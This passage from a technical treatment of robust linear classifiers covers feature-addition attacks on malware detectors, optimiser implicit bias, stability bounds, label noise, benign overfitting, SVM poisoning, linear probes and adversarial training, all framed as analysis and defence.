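Work from 2025 and 2026 uses the fact that adding material to an app is much easier than removing it. According to *More Is Never Less* (2026), an attack that only adds features can disguise every malware sample in all four configurations that Pierazzi and colleagues examined earlier. The paper proposes a detector whose malware score can't fall when features are added. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that such a detector is robust if the attacker can only raise feature values. It also proves the converse, that any robust classifier can be turned into one of this type by suitable processing of the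 features.

For a linear classifier, this design means having no negative weights on features that an attacker can add. The 2017 constraint produces this design when its lower limit is zero, but Demontis and colleagues tried only −1, −0.5 and −0.1. A lower limit of zero protects completely against added features, whereas a cap only makes them less effective. But the classifier then can't treat any of these features as a sign that an app is harmless.

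Researchers still use the capped classifier as a point of comparison. *REPLICANT* (2026), which reports 379,680 attack evaluations on Android detectors, lists it as the robust variant among the linear models. To handle malware that changes over the years, *REPLICANT* also combines training on attacked examples with active learning, in which people label selected new apps for retraining. It reports that the combination keeps the benefits of both.

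### The norm that training favours without a penalty

Training without any penalty also leads to a small value of some norm, and the optimiser determines which. Take the plus at (3, 2, 1) and the minus at (−3, −2, −1) again, and minimise the logistic loss starting from w = 0. The steepest direction is always along (3, 2, 1):

- Gradient descent follows it and keeps the weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1.
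- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, so it never leaves the first feature.
- Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and keeps all three equal.

These are the three directions in the earlier table of penalties.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent turns w towards the hard-margin direction on any separable data set. This explains Wu and Yu's observations on the digits. Once all the scores are large, an example's effect on w shrinks roughly like e^(−score), so the examples with the lowest scores dominate. The weight vector becomes a positive combination of those examples, each multiplied by its label, which is the form of the hard-margin solution.

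The margin approaches its maximum slowly. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the margin may still fall short of its maximum by an amount of order 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about 1,000 but this shortfall by only about 2.

The theorem applies to classifiers without an offset. Adding a feature that always equals 1 supplies an offset, but training then minimises ||w||² + b² instead of ||w||², which can give a different hyperplane. The scale of the constant feature matters too, because if it equals 10, the second term is b²/100.

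Coordinate descent with small enough steps leads to the separating hyperplane with the smallest sum of absolute weights, as Soudry and colleagues recount from earlier work. AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding one simple rule at a time, is coordinate descent on an exponential loss and has the same tendency.

Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its slope. This makes its steps resemble those of sign descent, which leads to a classifier whose largest weight is as small as possible. Papers on Adam call this the ℓ∞ or max-norm margin, after the norm of the weights. It protects against input changes with a limited sum of absolute values. Other papers name the same margin after the norm of those changes, ℓ1, so the label alone does not identify the margin.

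Adam's formula also contains a small constant that prevents division by zero, and this constant changes the eventual result. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that training on the full data set first comes close to the largest max-norm margin and approaches the largest Euclidean margin only much later. With step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, the steps start to resemble gradient descent after a time that grows with the squared logarithm of the constant. That square is about 340 for the common default of 10⁻⁸, so this can happen early. But the number of steps needed to reach a given Euclidean margin grows like a power of the constant's inverse, which is 10⁸ at the default, and most training runs will have ended long before then.

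The step sizes and batches also affect which margin training reaches. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, ignore the small constant and derive three regimes. For a linear classifier, shrinking step sizes lead to the max-norm margin, and constant step sizes do too under an extra condition on the slopes. Step sizes that grow faster than √t lead to a Euclidean margin with a separate scale for each feature. These scales depend on the course of training, so the effect is like rescaling the features without choosing the amounts. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean margin if it processes one example at a time.

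These results all concern separable data and training without a penalty. A simple way to avoid this dependence on the optimiser is to add a penalty on ||w||² and train until w stops changing, which gives the same weights with any optimiser that finds the minimum.

### When the optimiser's norm doesn't match the attack

*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) measures how much robustness a classifier can lose when the weight norm doesn't match the attack. The experiments used attacks whose largest coordinate was limited, and trained on worst-case perturbations, where the optimiser influences the solution in a similar way to limiting the norm.

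Their bounds assume a true weight vector w⋆ that labels every input correctly even after the worst perturbation of size ε. Among classifiers that fit the perturbed training data, the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights has a robust error of at most

(1/(2√n)) × [max||x||_∞ ||w⋆||₁ √(2 ln 2d) + ε||w⋆||₁]

plus a term that doesn't depend on the norm. For the one with the smallest Euclidean length, the bracket becomes

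max||x||₂ ||w⋆||₂ + ε√d ||w⋆||₂.

The factor √d is the same one that a limit on Euclidean length left open in the example with 100 features. How much it hurts depends on the true weights and the inputs:

| True weights | Inputs | Small ε | Larger ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Sparse | Similar | Sum of absolute weights better |
| Sparse | Dense | Sum of absolute weights better | Sum of absolute weights better |
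| Dense | Sparse | Euclidean better | Euclidean better |
| Dense | Dense | Similar | Similar |

Suppose d = 10,000 and the true weights and every input have ten non-zero entries of size 1. At ε = 0, the brackets are 44.5 for the sum of absolute weights and 10 for the Euclidean length. The table lists these as "similar" because the gap comes only from the logarithm. At ε = 0.5, they are 49.5 and 168. The third row of the table is an exception to the rule of matching the penalty to the attack, because forcing the weights to be sparse discards too much information when many features matter but each input contains only a few of them.

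These bounds are upper limits on the error, so a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a better classifier. In simulations, Tsilivis and colleagues measured the gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data for gradient descent and coordinate descent. With dense weights and dense inputs, the two methods did about equally well in ordinary training. In robust training with few examples, gradient descent's gap was more than 20 percentage points larger, although the bounds had predicted little difference. When only four true weights were non-zero, coordinate descent did better even in ordinary training, and its advantage grew under attack. With dense true weights and very sparse inputs, it had no advantage.

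The advantage also disappears at the largest ε for which some hyperplane classifies all the perturbed training examples correctly, because every method must then return the same hyperplane.

Gradient descent can do as well as coordinate descent if each weight is written as wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ² and u and v are trained instead. The classifier is still linear in its inputs, but the smallest value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² that produces a given wⱼ is |wⱼ|, so keeping the Euclidean length of u and v together small also keeps the sum of absolute weights small. The proof covers only convergence to a stationary point, which may not be the minimum, but in the simulations this version also generalised much better than ordinary gradient descent.

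The optimiser also affects the robustness of networks, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s in MNIST, using gradient descent and sign descent. In ordinary training the choice made little difference. In training against changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points better on test images, averaged over three runs. In a linear classifier, by contrast, sign descent leads to evenly spread weights, which are the wrong kind for resisting this attack. With convolutional networks, gradient descent did better, by a margin that grew with larger perturbations and fewer training images. The rule for matching norms therefore doesn't hold for networks, so the only way to find the better optimiser is to measure robust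 accuracy with each.

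## How far single training points and wrong labels move the hyperplane

Changing a single training example can turn the hyperplane by nearly a right angle or leave it exactly where it was.

### Deleting one example

In the five-point example, removing the positive at (−1, 0.1) turns the hard-margin line from x₁ + 20x₂ = 0 to x₁ = 0, an angle of arctan 20, or 87 degrees. Removing one of the two positives at (1, 0), or one of the two negatives at (−1, 0), does not move the line, because the duplicate imposes the same constraint.

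The leave-one-out error summarises such deletions. For each example, train on the other n − 1, classify the one left out, and count the share of mistakes. Both the hard-margin and the soft-margin classifier satisfy

leave-one-out error ≤ (number of support vectors) / n.

An example that isn't a support vector has αᵢ = 0, so removing it leaves the solution optimal, and that solution classifies the example correctly. Only support vectors can therefore be misclassified when left out of training. On the real-life problem where Cortes and Vapnik counted 3% support vectors, the leave-one-out error could be at most 3%.

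The bound also applies to new data. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) prove that the leave-one-out error, averaged over training sets of size n, equals the average error on new examples after training on n − 1 examples. The expected share of support vectors is therefore an upper limit on the average error on new examples.

The bound on leave-one-out error can be very loose. All five points sit exactly at the hard margin, so the bound is 100%, but the error is 20% because only the odd point is misclassified when left out. Leave-one-out error also counts mistakes without measuring how far the line moves. If there were thousands of copies of the ordinary points, the odd point would add almost nothing to the error, but deleting it would still turn the hard-margin line by 87 degrees.

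### How the penalty limits the movement

Bousquet and Elisseeff bound the movement itself. Write the soft-margin objective as the average hinge loss plus λ||w||², leave out the offset, and let r be the length of the longest input. Deleting any one example then moves w by at most r/(2λn), and changes the score of any input of length up to r by at most

r² / (2λn).

Each example has weight 1/n in the average loss, and the slope of its hinge loss is at most r, so deleting it changes the slope of the objective by at most r/n. Because the penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least 2λ in every direction, the minimum moves by at most r/(2λn). The same bound holds for the logistic loss, which is no steeper.

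Since C = 1/(2λn), the limit on the movement of w is simply rC. This matches the earlier observation that C caps each example's contribution to w. On the five points, with r = 1.005, deleting the odd positive has these effects:

| C | Bound on the movement of w | Actual movement | Turn of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 6° |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 45° |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 84° |
| 200 | 201 | 20 | 87° |

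The other examples cancel the deleted example's horizontal pull, so only its small vertical pull remains. The bound is ten times too large here because it does not account for this cancellation.

More data shrinks the bound on how far a single training point can move w only if λ stays fixed. Keeping C fixed as n grows lowers λ in proportion, so the bound stays at rC. Flipping one label amounts to deleting an example and adding another, so it moves w by at most r/(λn). Flipping a share η of the labels therefore moves w by at most ηr/λ, and more data doesn't reduce this bound even when λ is fixed.

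The bound can certify individual predictions without refitting the classifier. With n = 1,000, λ = 0.01 and inputs of length at most 1, deleting any one training example changes a score by at most 0.05, so every input with an absolute score above 0.05 keeps its predicted class.

The theory is much weaker as a guarantee of accuracy. Bousquet and Elisseeff also use stability to derive an upper limit on the error rate. For the same numbers at 95% confidence, that limit is the training loss plus nearly 8, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. They also point out that a stable procedure has to accept some training errors, so their approach doesn't suit methods that only minimise the empirical risk.

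Their proof leaves out the offset, and they call including it an open question. The bound does cover an offset treated as the weight on a constant feature of 1 and penalised like every other weight, with r² raised by 1. In *Leave One Out Error, Stability, and Generalization of Voting Combinations of Classifiers*, Evgeniou, Pontil and Elisseeff extend this kind of analysis to groups of classifiers that vote, including a variant of bagging that trains each classifier on a random part of the data.

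### A check by refitting

For a particular classifier, refitting gives the exact answer:

1. List the support vectors. Deleting any other example leaves the hyperplane where it is.
2. Refit without each support vector in turn, with the same C.
3. Record the angle between the old and new weight vectors, the change in the offset, and the share of held-out examples whose predicted class changes.
4. Compute robust accuracy at the chosen ε for each refit.

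The hyperplane can turn a long way without changing many predictions. Deleting the odd point turns the line by 87 degrees but changes none of the predictions for the ordinary points. Those points also end up farther from the line, and only the robust accuracy in step 4 reflects this.

If there are too many support vectors to refit without each one, the refits can start with those that have the largest αᵢ||xᵢ||. When the classifier has no offset, the stability argument shows that deleting example i moves the hyperplane by at most this product, so deleting an example with a small product can't move it much.

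Deleting training points one at a time can miss the effect of points that are nearly identical. If the training set had two unusual positives at (−1, 0.1), deleting either one would change nothing, but deleting both would turn the line by 87 degrees. Near-duplicates, such as several messages from one sender, should therefore be deleted together.

### Why a distant wrong label pulls so hard

A wrong label does more damage the further its example lies from the boundary. Suppose a classifier has one feature and no offset, and its training set contains 100 correctly labelled examples, 50 positives at 1 and 50 negatives at −1, plus one negative at −t mislabelled as positive. A positive weight classifies the 100 correctly, and a negative weight misclassifies all of them.

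At w = 0, each of the 100 ordinary examples pulls the weight upwards with strength C, and the mislabelled one pulls it downwards with strength Ct. For every C, the fitted weight is therefore positive if t is below 100 and negative if t is above 100, where the one wrong label outweighs the 100 right ones. The logistic loss has the same threshold, because it halves all the pulls at w = 0.

The hinge loss rises at a constant rate as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the hyperplane, and the logistic loss does nearly the same. The 0-1 loss would count one error however far the example moves, but it is impractical to minimise. The cap on αᵢ does not bound the product αᵢxᵢ that enters the weight vector, because xᵢ can still be large. Limiting the features to a plausible range before training bounds xᵢ as well.

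### Random label noise and convex losses

Distant outliers aren't necessary for trouble. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010), four examples of length at most 1 are enough. All four are positive, the classifier has no offset, and γ is a small number:

- one example at (1, 0);
- one at (γ, 5γ);
- two at (γ, −γ).

The weight vector (1, 0) classifies all four examples correctly. Random noise then flips each label with probability η. Long and Servedio prove that for any η between 0 and ½, and any loss in a broad convex class that includes the logistic loss, there is a γ for which the minimiser misclassifies two of the four original examples, which is no better than random guessing.

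Their definition requires a smooth loss, which excludes the hinge loss, but the hinge loss fails on the same examples. With γ = 0.01 and no noise, w = (100, 0) gives every example a score of at least 1, so the loss is zero. The example at (1, 0) then has a score of 100, so each copy of it with a flipped label has a loss of 101.

With 10% noise, shrinking the first weight to 1 reduces the average loss by 2.48. The second weight has to rise to 19.8 to keep the example at (γ, 5γ) at a score of 1. This lowers the scores of the two examples at (γ, −γ) to −0.19, which misclassifies them, but raises the average loss by only 0.48. The minimum is therefore at w = (1, 19.8), where half the examples are misclassified. The minimum of the logistic loss is nearby, at about (2.3, 18.8).

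The same sums give the noise level at which the hinge loss fails. It classifies all four examples correctly as long as

η / (1 − 2η) < 2.4γ,

which for γ = 0.01 means noise below 2.3%. The theorem is sometimes taken to mean that any amount of noise ruins any convex method, but the data set depends on the noise rate. For a given data set, this formula shows a low enough rate doing no harm, and the tolerable rate shrinks with the margin. Long and Servedio themselves leave open whether convex methods can tolerate noise at rates that depend on γ.

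They show that two common remedies fail: stopping training early, after any number of rounds, and limiting the sum of absolute weights to a value set before seeing the data. In one experiment, they used 4,000 examples with 21 features, each 1 or −1, and a majority vote of the features gave the correct label for every example. They then flipped 10% of the labels. After 100 rounds, three boosting methods, including AdaBoost, had average training errors of 27% to 33%.

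A classifier with an offset can get all four positive examples right by calling everything positive, as *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) mentions in a footnote. Reversing the sign of every feature and the label in half the copies of each example prevents this. The data are then symmetric, so an offset of zero is optimal and the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

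### A loss that random flips don't disturb

Van Rooyen and colleagues propose the unhinged loss, 1 − s, where s = y(w·x + b) as before. Unlike the hinge loss, it keeps falling below zero as the score of a correctly classified example grows.

Flipping a label changes s to −s, and the unhinged losses of s and −s always add to 2. Averaging over random flips at rate η therefore multiplies the loss by 1 − 2η and adds a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of the classifiers. Apart from rescaling and added constants, the unhinged loss is the only convex loss with that property.

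With a penalty on ||w||² and no offset, the solution points along the average of yᵢxᵢ. When the classes are of equal size, the nearest-centroid classifier has the same direction. On Long and Servedio's examples, the average is (0.2575, 0.0075), and using it as w classifies all four correctly.

A soft-margin classifier also points in this direction if C is at most 1/(nr²). A strong Euclidean penalty, which a small C imposes, therefore protects against random label flips, but Long and Servedio's limit on the sum of absolute weights does not.

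Van Rooyen and colleagues drew 800 noisy training examples from Long and Servedio's points, used almost no penalty, and measured the error on 1,000 clean test examples, averaged over 125 trials:

| Labels flipped | Hinge loss | Unhinged loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 15% | 0% |
| 20% | 21% | 0% |
| 30% | 38% | 0% |
| 40% | 42% | 0% |
| 49% | 47% | 34% |

The results on real data were less one-sided. On the iris data set with 40% of the labels flipped, the hinge loss had an error of 35% and the unhinged loss 13%. On another data set, the unhinged loss had an error of 19% without label noise, against 5% for the hinge loss, and it had the lower error only once the noise reached 20%.

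Six years later, Long and Servedio replied with a second construction in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021). A quarter of the examples lie at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ), all of them positive. The direction (1, 0) again classifies every example correctly. For γ = 0.05, the average is about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the examples at (γ, −2γ) a negative score. The unhinged loss therefore gets half the examples wrong even without label noise. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that noise does not change its error, so it also gets half wrong with noise.

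The answer is stable but poor, as with the procedure that ignores its data. The unhinged loss also does not help against the distant mislabelled point at −t, which moves the average across zero at the same t = 100.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* that the restriction to linear separators, rather than the losses or the algorithms, causes Long and Servedio's result. Van Rooyen and colleagues had already argued that many ordinary losses are robust to random label flips if the class of functions is rich enough to contain the best rule for the noisy data. A hyperplane involves a trade-off between a few errors with large losses and many with small losses, which a curved boundary may avoid. For someone committed to a linear classifier, it is therefore worth including strong Euclidean penalties in the sweep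 over C whenever the labels are doubtful, and scoring the sweep on examples with carefully checked labels.

### Fitting noisy labels can leave clean accuracy intact

Unlike in the earlier cases, fitting wrong labels can barely reduce accuracy on new data when there are far more features than examples. This is called benign overfitting. Chatterji and Long (2020) prove it for the hard-margin classifier in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*.

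In their model the two classes have means μ and −μ, and each input adds independent noise to its class mean. An adversary may corrupt a small share η of the labels. If d is large enough compared with n, the training data are separable with high probability, and the hard-margin classifier's error on new examples with equally noisy labels is at most

η + exp(−c||μ||⁴/d),

where c is a constant. When random flips cause the noise, no classifier can get below η, so a small second term means the classifier is nearly optimal even though it has fitted every wrong label.

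High-dimensional noise makes this possible. The noise in one example has a squared length of order d, but its dot product with the noise in another example is of order √d. Training can bring a mislabelled example to the required score by adding about 1/d times that example's noise to w. This changes the example's score by about 1 and a new input's score by only about 1/√d. Chatterji and Long compare the irrelevant features to slack variables, because these features let the classifier satisfy a constraint without distorting the useful weights.

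The result requires d to exceed both n||μ||² and n² ln(n/δ), up to unspecified constants, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Too many useless features also hurt, since d appears in the denominator of the exponent. In a simulation with 100 examples, 5% label noise and 100 weakly informative features, Chatterji and Long raised the total number of features from 100 to 3,000. Training error was always zero, while test error fell and then rose.

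They also cite a result that, in a related model with enough features, every training example is a support vector. The leave-one-out bound on the error is then 100%, even if the classifier is accurate.

### Is it harmless for robust accuracy too?

In this kind of model, high clean accuracy guarantees some average Euclidean distance from the hyperplane. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The signed distances of a class from the hyperplane then have a standard deviation of 1, so 99% accuracy on correctly labelled inputs requires a mean signed distance of 2.33. A Euclidean attack of size 1 lowers that accuracy to 91%.

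The same classifier may be very brittle in the largest-coordinate norm, like the earlier classifier with 10,000 weak features, whose accuracy fell to chance when every feature shifted slightly.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) adds worst-case perturbations to Chatterji and Long's model. It proves that, for moderate ε and little label noise, a classifier trained on the perturbed examples can fit all the noisy labels and still come close to the best possible clean and robust errors. The gap between the clean and robust errors grows with p, the index of the attack norm, which agrees with the weak-features example.

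Other work reaches the opposite verdict. *How benign is benign overfitting?*, as Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, recount, argued that any classifier trained to zero error on noisy labels has a high robust error, even if its clean error is low. That proof assumed that much of the data lies in dense balls containing a single class each. Paleka and Sanyal drop the assumption about the balls. Let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover all possible inputs. Once

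n ≥ (8N/η) ln(2N/δ),

every classifier that fits all the noisy labels has a robust error of at least 25% at budget ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. With so many examples, a large share of inputs have a mislabelled example of their own class within ε, and moving an input to that example's position flips the decision.

However, N usually grows exponentially with d. For handwritten digits at ε = 0.2 in the largest-coordinate norm, Paleka and Sanyal calculate that the theorem would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, although experiments show a strong effect with 50,000. They also prove that without further assumptions no such guarantee can hold for realistic sample sizes, because some classifiers fit the noise robustly. The boundaries of those classifiers wrap around single points, which a hyperplane can't do.

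For linear classifiers, the theorem matters most when the data form a few tight clusters in a high-dimensional space. With ten clusters that fit into balls of radius ε/2, 10% label noise and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires n to be about 4,800. If d is also 4,800 and the points are in general position, a hyperplane can fit all the noisy labels, but only by using tiny differences between points in the same cluster, as in the five-point example.

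The two conclusions therefore apply to different kinds of data. Fitting wrong labels does little damage when all the examples are far apart, but a lot when examples with opposite labels are close together. A robust true model does not always prevent this damage. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) analyses cases where the true model withstands attack but fitting the noise makes the adversarial risk grow very large.

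The source of the wrong labels also matters. Paleka and Sanyal prove that flipping labels uniformly at random guarantees nearly as much robust error as choosing the same number of flips to do the most harm, given slightly more data and a slightly larger ε. In their experiments, mistakes by human labellers did less harm than random flips at the same rate. Testing with random flips may therefore overestimate the damage from ordinary labelling errors.

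### Inserted training points

An attacker who can add training examples controls both their positions and their labels. Security researchers call adding such examples poisoning. It threatens classifiers retrained on data collected during use, such as spam filters, and does not change the test inputs.

Biggio and colleagues studied the attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). They assumed that the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and adds an example where it most increases the error on a separate validation set. A later chapter on the same work, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), describes the aim as making the classifier misclassify as many test examples as possible. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single added example raised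 the error on MNIST digits to between 15% and 20%.

The stability bound shows when one example could have so much influence. Inserting an example is a deletion in reverse, so without an offset it changes scores by at most r²C. A digit with 100 fully inked pixels has length 10, so with C = 1 the bound is 100, which is too large to rule out a large effect. With C = 0.001 the bound is 0.1. Assuming full knowledge makes the experiment a worst case, but a reasonable one for testing a defence.

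Even the best known poisoning attacks do little damage to undefended linear classifiers on some data sets. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) work out the most damaging attack possible on Gaussian classes with a given number of inserted points. They prove that linear classifiers can withstand it if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the set of positions open to the attacker is small. They argue that these conditions largely explain why the same attacks do much more damage on some benchmark data sets than on others.

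All three conditions are consistent with the stability bound. A small set of permitted positions keeps r small, so each inserted point moves the scores less. Well-separated classes with little variation have few scores near zero, so the same movement changes fewer predictions. Of the three, the person fitting the classifier can most easily control the permitted positions, by rejecting or clipping training inputs outside a plausible range. This doesn't stop an attacker who stays within the range, so the range needs to be tight.

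### Linear probes on language-model activations

Many linear classifiers today take their inputs from inside a language model. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on these activations to detect a property of the text, such as its topic or whether a statement is true. There may be only a few hundred labelled examples, so the number of input dimensions d often exceeds the number of examples n.

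Cover's formula implies that a probe with 4,096 activations can separate 500 texts in general position however they are labelled, so 100% training accuracy is no evidence that the model represents the property. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels is a useful comparison because training accuracy will stay the same and only accuracy on held-out texts will differ.

Benign overfitting offers little reassurance here. Even with the unspecified constant set to 1 and δ to 0.05, Chatterji and Long's condition d ≥ n² ln(n/δ) allows at most 25 training texts for 4,096 activations. Their model also assumes that noise is independent across features after a suitable rotation, but texts written from one template can have nearly identical activations, and a single wrong label does the most damage in such tight clusters.

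How much the choice of probe matters depends on the task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study of probes that use only a few features, lists scores for many tasks. On one task, the nine scores in a row range from 0.991 to 1.000, too close together for a useful comparison. On a task labelled as part of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the scores range from 0.551 to 0.856. Robustness comparisons between probes should therefore include tasks on which scores aren't already nearly perfect.

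For probes, the refitting check is more informative if it leaves out all the texts from one template or source, rather than one text at a time, and tests the refitted probe on the group left out. When nearly every text is a support vector, deleting a single text will usually move the hyperplane only slightly, and any near-duplicates still in the training data will hide its influence. Testing on the omitted group also measures how well the probe performs on texts unlike its training data. Refitting several times, each time with a different random 5% of the labels flipped, gives the spread in angle and held-out accuracy that labelling mistakes could cause. If that spread is as large as the difference between two probes, the data aren't enough to determine which is better.

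## Training against worst-case perturbations

A penalty on the weights protects against changed inputs indirectly, by keeping w short. Adversarial training instead finds, for each training example, the change of size at most ε that raises the loss most, and minimises the average of these worst-case losses.

### The loss in closed form

The worst perturbation of size ε lowers s = y(w·x + b) by ε||w||_q, as in the calculation of robust accuracy. The hinge and logistic losses never fall when s falls, so the worst-case loss of an example is the ordinary loss evaluated at

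s − ε||w||_q.

Since the worst perturbation doesn't depend on x, all the training examples of one class move by the same amount in the same direction.

The worst-case loss is still convex in w and b, because ||w||_q is convex and the loss never increases as s increases. Therefore, when a linear classifier is trained adversarially, every local minimum is a global minimum.

In Xu and colleagues' model, where all the examples share one budget, the norm of w appears once, outside the losses. Here it appears inside the loss of every example, and its effect depends on where the example lies. Suppose ε||w||_q = 1. An example with s = 5 has a hinge loss of zero with or without the perturbation. For an example with s = 0.5, the perturbation raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.5. Only examples near the hyperplane or on the wrong side of it penalize a large norm, and each adds the full ε||w||_q to the total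 loss.

### The robust max-margin classifier

If some hyperplane classifies every perturbed training example correctly, lengthening w drives the worst-case loss towards zero, just as in ordinary training on separable data. The counterpart of the hard-margin classifier is then the robust max-margin classifier, which solves

minimise ||w||² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 + ε||w||_q for every i.

The robust maximum-margin classifier has the largest Euclidean margin after the worst-case perturbation of size ε is applied to each example. Dividing its margin constraint by ||w||_q shows that every example must lie more than ε from the hyperplane in the attack norm. A solution therefore exists only if ε is smaller than the largest margin that any hyperplane achieves in that norm.

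When perturbations are Euclidean and every example has the same budget, training against the worst case yields the hard-margin classifier with a longer weight vector, as Salehi and Hassibi (2020) prove in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*. The attack reduces every example's distance to any hyperplane by the same ε, so the hyperplane with the largest margin stays the same.

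Unequal perturbation budgets change the hyperplane because an example with a larger budget has to lie farther from it. Salehi and Hassibi simulated 100 examples with 40 features and allowed perturbations on 40% of the examples. The robust classifier had a similar error rate to the standard one when the perturbations were small, and a lower one when they were large.

With other norms, the hyperplane can rotate even if all budgets are equal. Feng and Paudice give an example with two positive points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), a classifier with no offset, and a budget of ¼ per coordinate.

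| Direction of w | Euclidean margin | Same margin after the attack | Margin in the largest-coordinate norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1)/√5, hard-margin | 0.559 | 0.224 | 0.417 |
| (1, 0), robust max-margin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Against positive weights, the attack moves the examples to (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼). The first example's second feature is now 0, so any weight on that feature uses up some of the weight vector's length without raising the lowest score. For budgets ε between 0 and ¼, the robust direction is proportional to (½ − ε, ¼ − ε), so it turns gradually from the direction in one row of the table to the direction in the other.

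Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) describe the general pattern in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. The robust max-margin classifier minimises a mixture of ||w||₂ and ||w||_q among the hyperplanes that separate the original data. As ε approaches the largest value for which a solution exists, the classifier approaches the one with the largest margin in the attack norm.

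### Budgets larger than the margin

Once ε exceeds the largest margin in the attack norm, every hyperplane gets some perturbed example wrong, and the worst-case loss has a minimum at a finite w. Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training is then equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on ||w||_q. Their proof is for the exponential loss e^(−s), for which the reason fits on one line:

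e^(−(s − ε||w||_q)) = e^(ε||w||_q) × e^(−s).

The first factor is the same for every example. Taking logarithms, adversarial training minimises the logarithm of the average clean loss plus ε||w||_q.

With the hinge loss, the match is no longer exact, but the behaviour changes at the same point. The table shows this for the five-point example, whose hard margin is 0.05. It lists the w that minimises the worst-case hinge loss under Euclidean perturbations, or the shortest such w if there are several.

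| Budget ε per example | Tilt from the vertical line | Distance of the four ordinary examples | Signed distance of the odd example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 87° | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.06 | 53° | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| 0.1 | 27° | 0.89 | −0.84 |
| 0.2 | 12° | 0.98 | −0.96 |

At ε = 0.04, adversarial training returns the brittle hard-margin line, because that line withstands a shift of 0.04. Training with a small ε as a precaution may therefore give no protection against larger shifts. When ε is slightly above the margin, the odd example becomes impossible to protect, and the line turns back towards the vertical.

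### What gradient descent does

In practice, most people run gradient descent and recompute the worst perturbation before every step. Li and colleagues prove that, if the perturbed data are separable, the direction of w converges to the robust max-margin direction. Their proof for largest-coordinate attacks needs step sizes that shrink exponentially as d grows, which nobody uses. Feng and Paudice remove this restriction and prove convergence for any constant step size. They also improve the guaranteed rate. After t steps, the distance between the unit vector along w and the robust direction is at most of order

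ln ln t / ln t,

where the earlier result gave 1/√(ln t).

No better general rate is possible, because on their two-point data set the distance divided by ln ln t / ln t tends to 1. We can see why from a rough calculation. The perturbed example at (¼, 0) makes the first weight grow like 4 ln t. The one at (¼, ¼) also increases the second weight, by amounts that shrink slightly faster than 1/t and whose sum grows like 4 ln ln t. The second weight therefore keeps growing but becomes small relative to the first.

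If the limiting formula already holds after a million steps, w is still about 11 degrees from the robust direction at that point, and about 7 degrees after 10¹² steps. But at 11 degrees the margin after the attack is 0.245 instead of 0.25, so training longer on this data set is not worthwhile.

For Euclidean attacks, adversarial training can converge faster than ordinary gradient descent, which approaches the same hard-margin classifier at a rate of 1/ln t. Li and colleagues set ε just below the margin, with a gap that depends on the planned number of steps T, and get a directional error of order 1/√T up to logarithmic factors. When little margin is left after the attack, w must be very long to bring the loss down. The part of w that points away from the hard-margin direction stays bounded, so its relative size shrinks as w grows. Choosing ε this way requires knowing the margin, which is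 part of what one is trying to find.

In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a large constant step size may make the loss fluctuate at first, but after some point it only falls. Feng and Paudice prove that this is not guaranteed in adversarial training. For any ε below 2 and any training time T above 64/ε, they construct a data set on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. If training continues forever, the loss increases infinitely often.

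The data set consists of one example. Its first feature is 2, and its 16T⁴ other features all equal 1/(4T²), far below ε. The attack can flip the sign of each small feature, so their weights should be zero. Instead, gradient descent keeps overshooting, and the weights swing back and forth across zero. Each weight is tiny, but together they make ε||w||₁ larger than the contribution of the useful first feature.

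With ε = 1 the smallest such example has about 286 million features, so the result matters more for uniform guarantees than for ordinary data. On any fixed data set whose perturbed examples are separable, the loss still goes to zero at a rate of about 1/t. The instability comes from gradient descent rather than from the problem itself. For largest-coordinate attacks, writing ||w||₁ as a sum of upper bounds on the absolute weights turns the robust max-margin problem into a quadratic program, which a standard solver can solve without oscillating around the corner at zero.

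### Refitting completely between attacks

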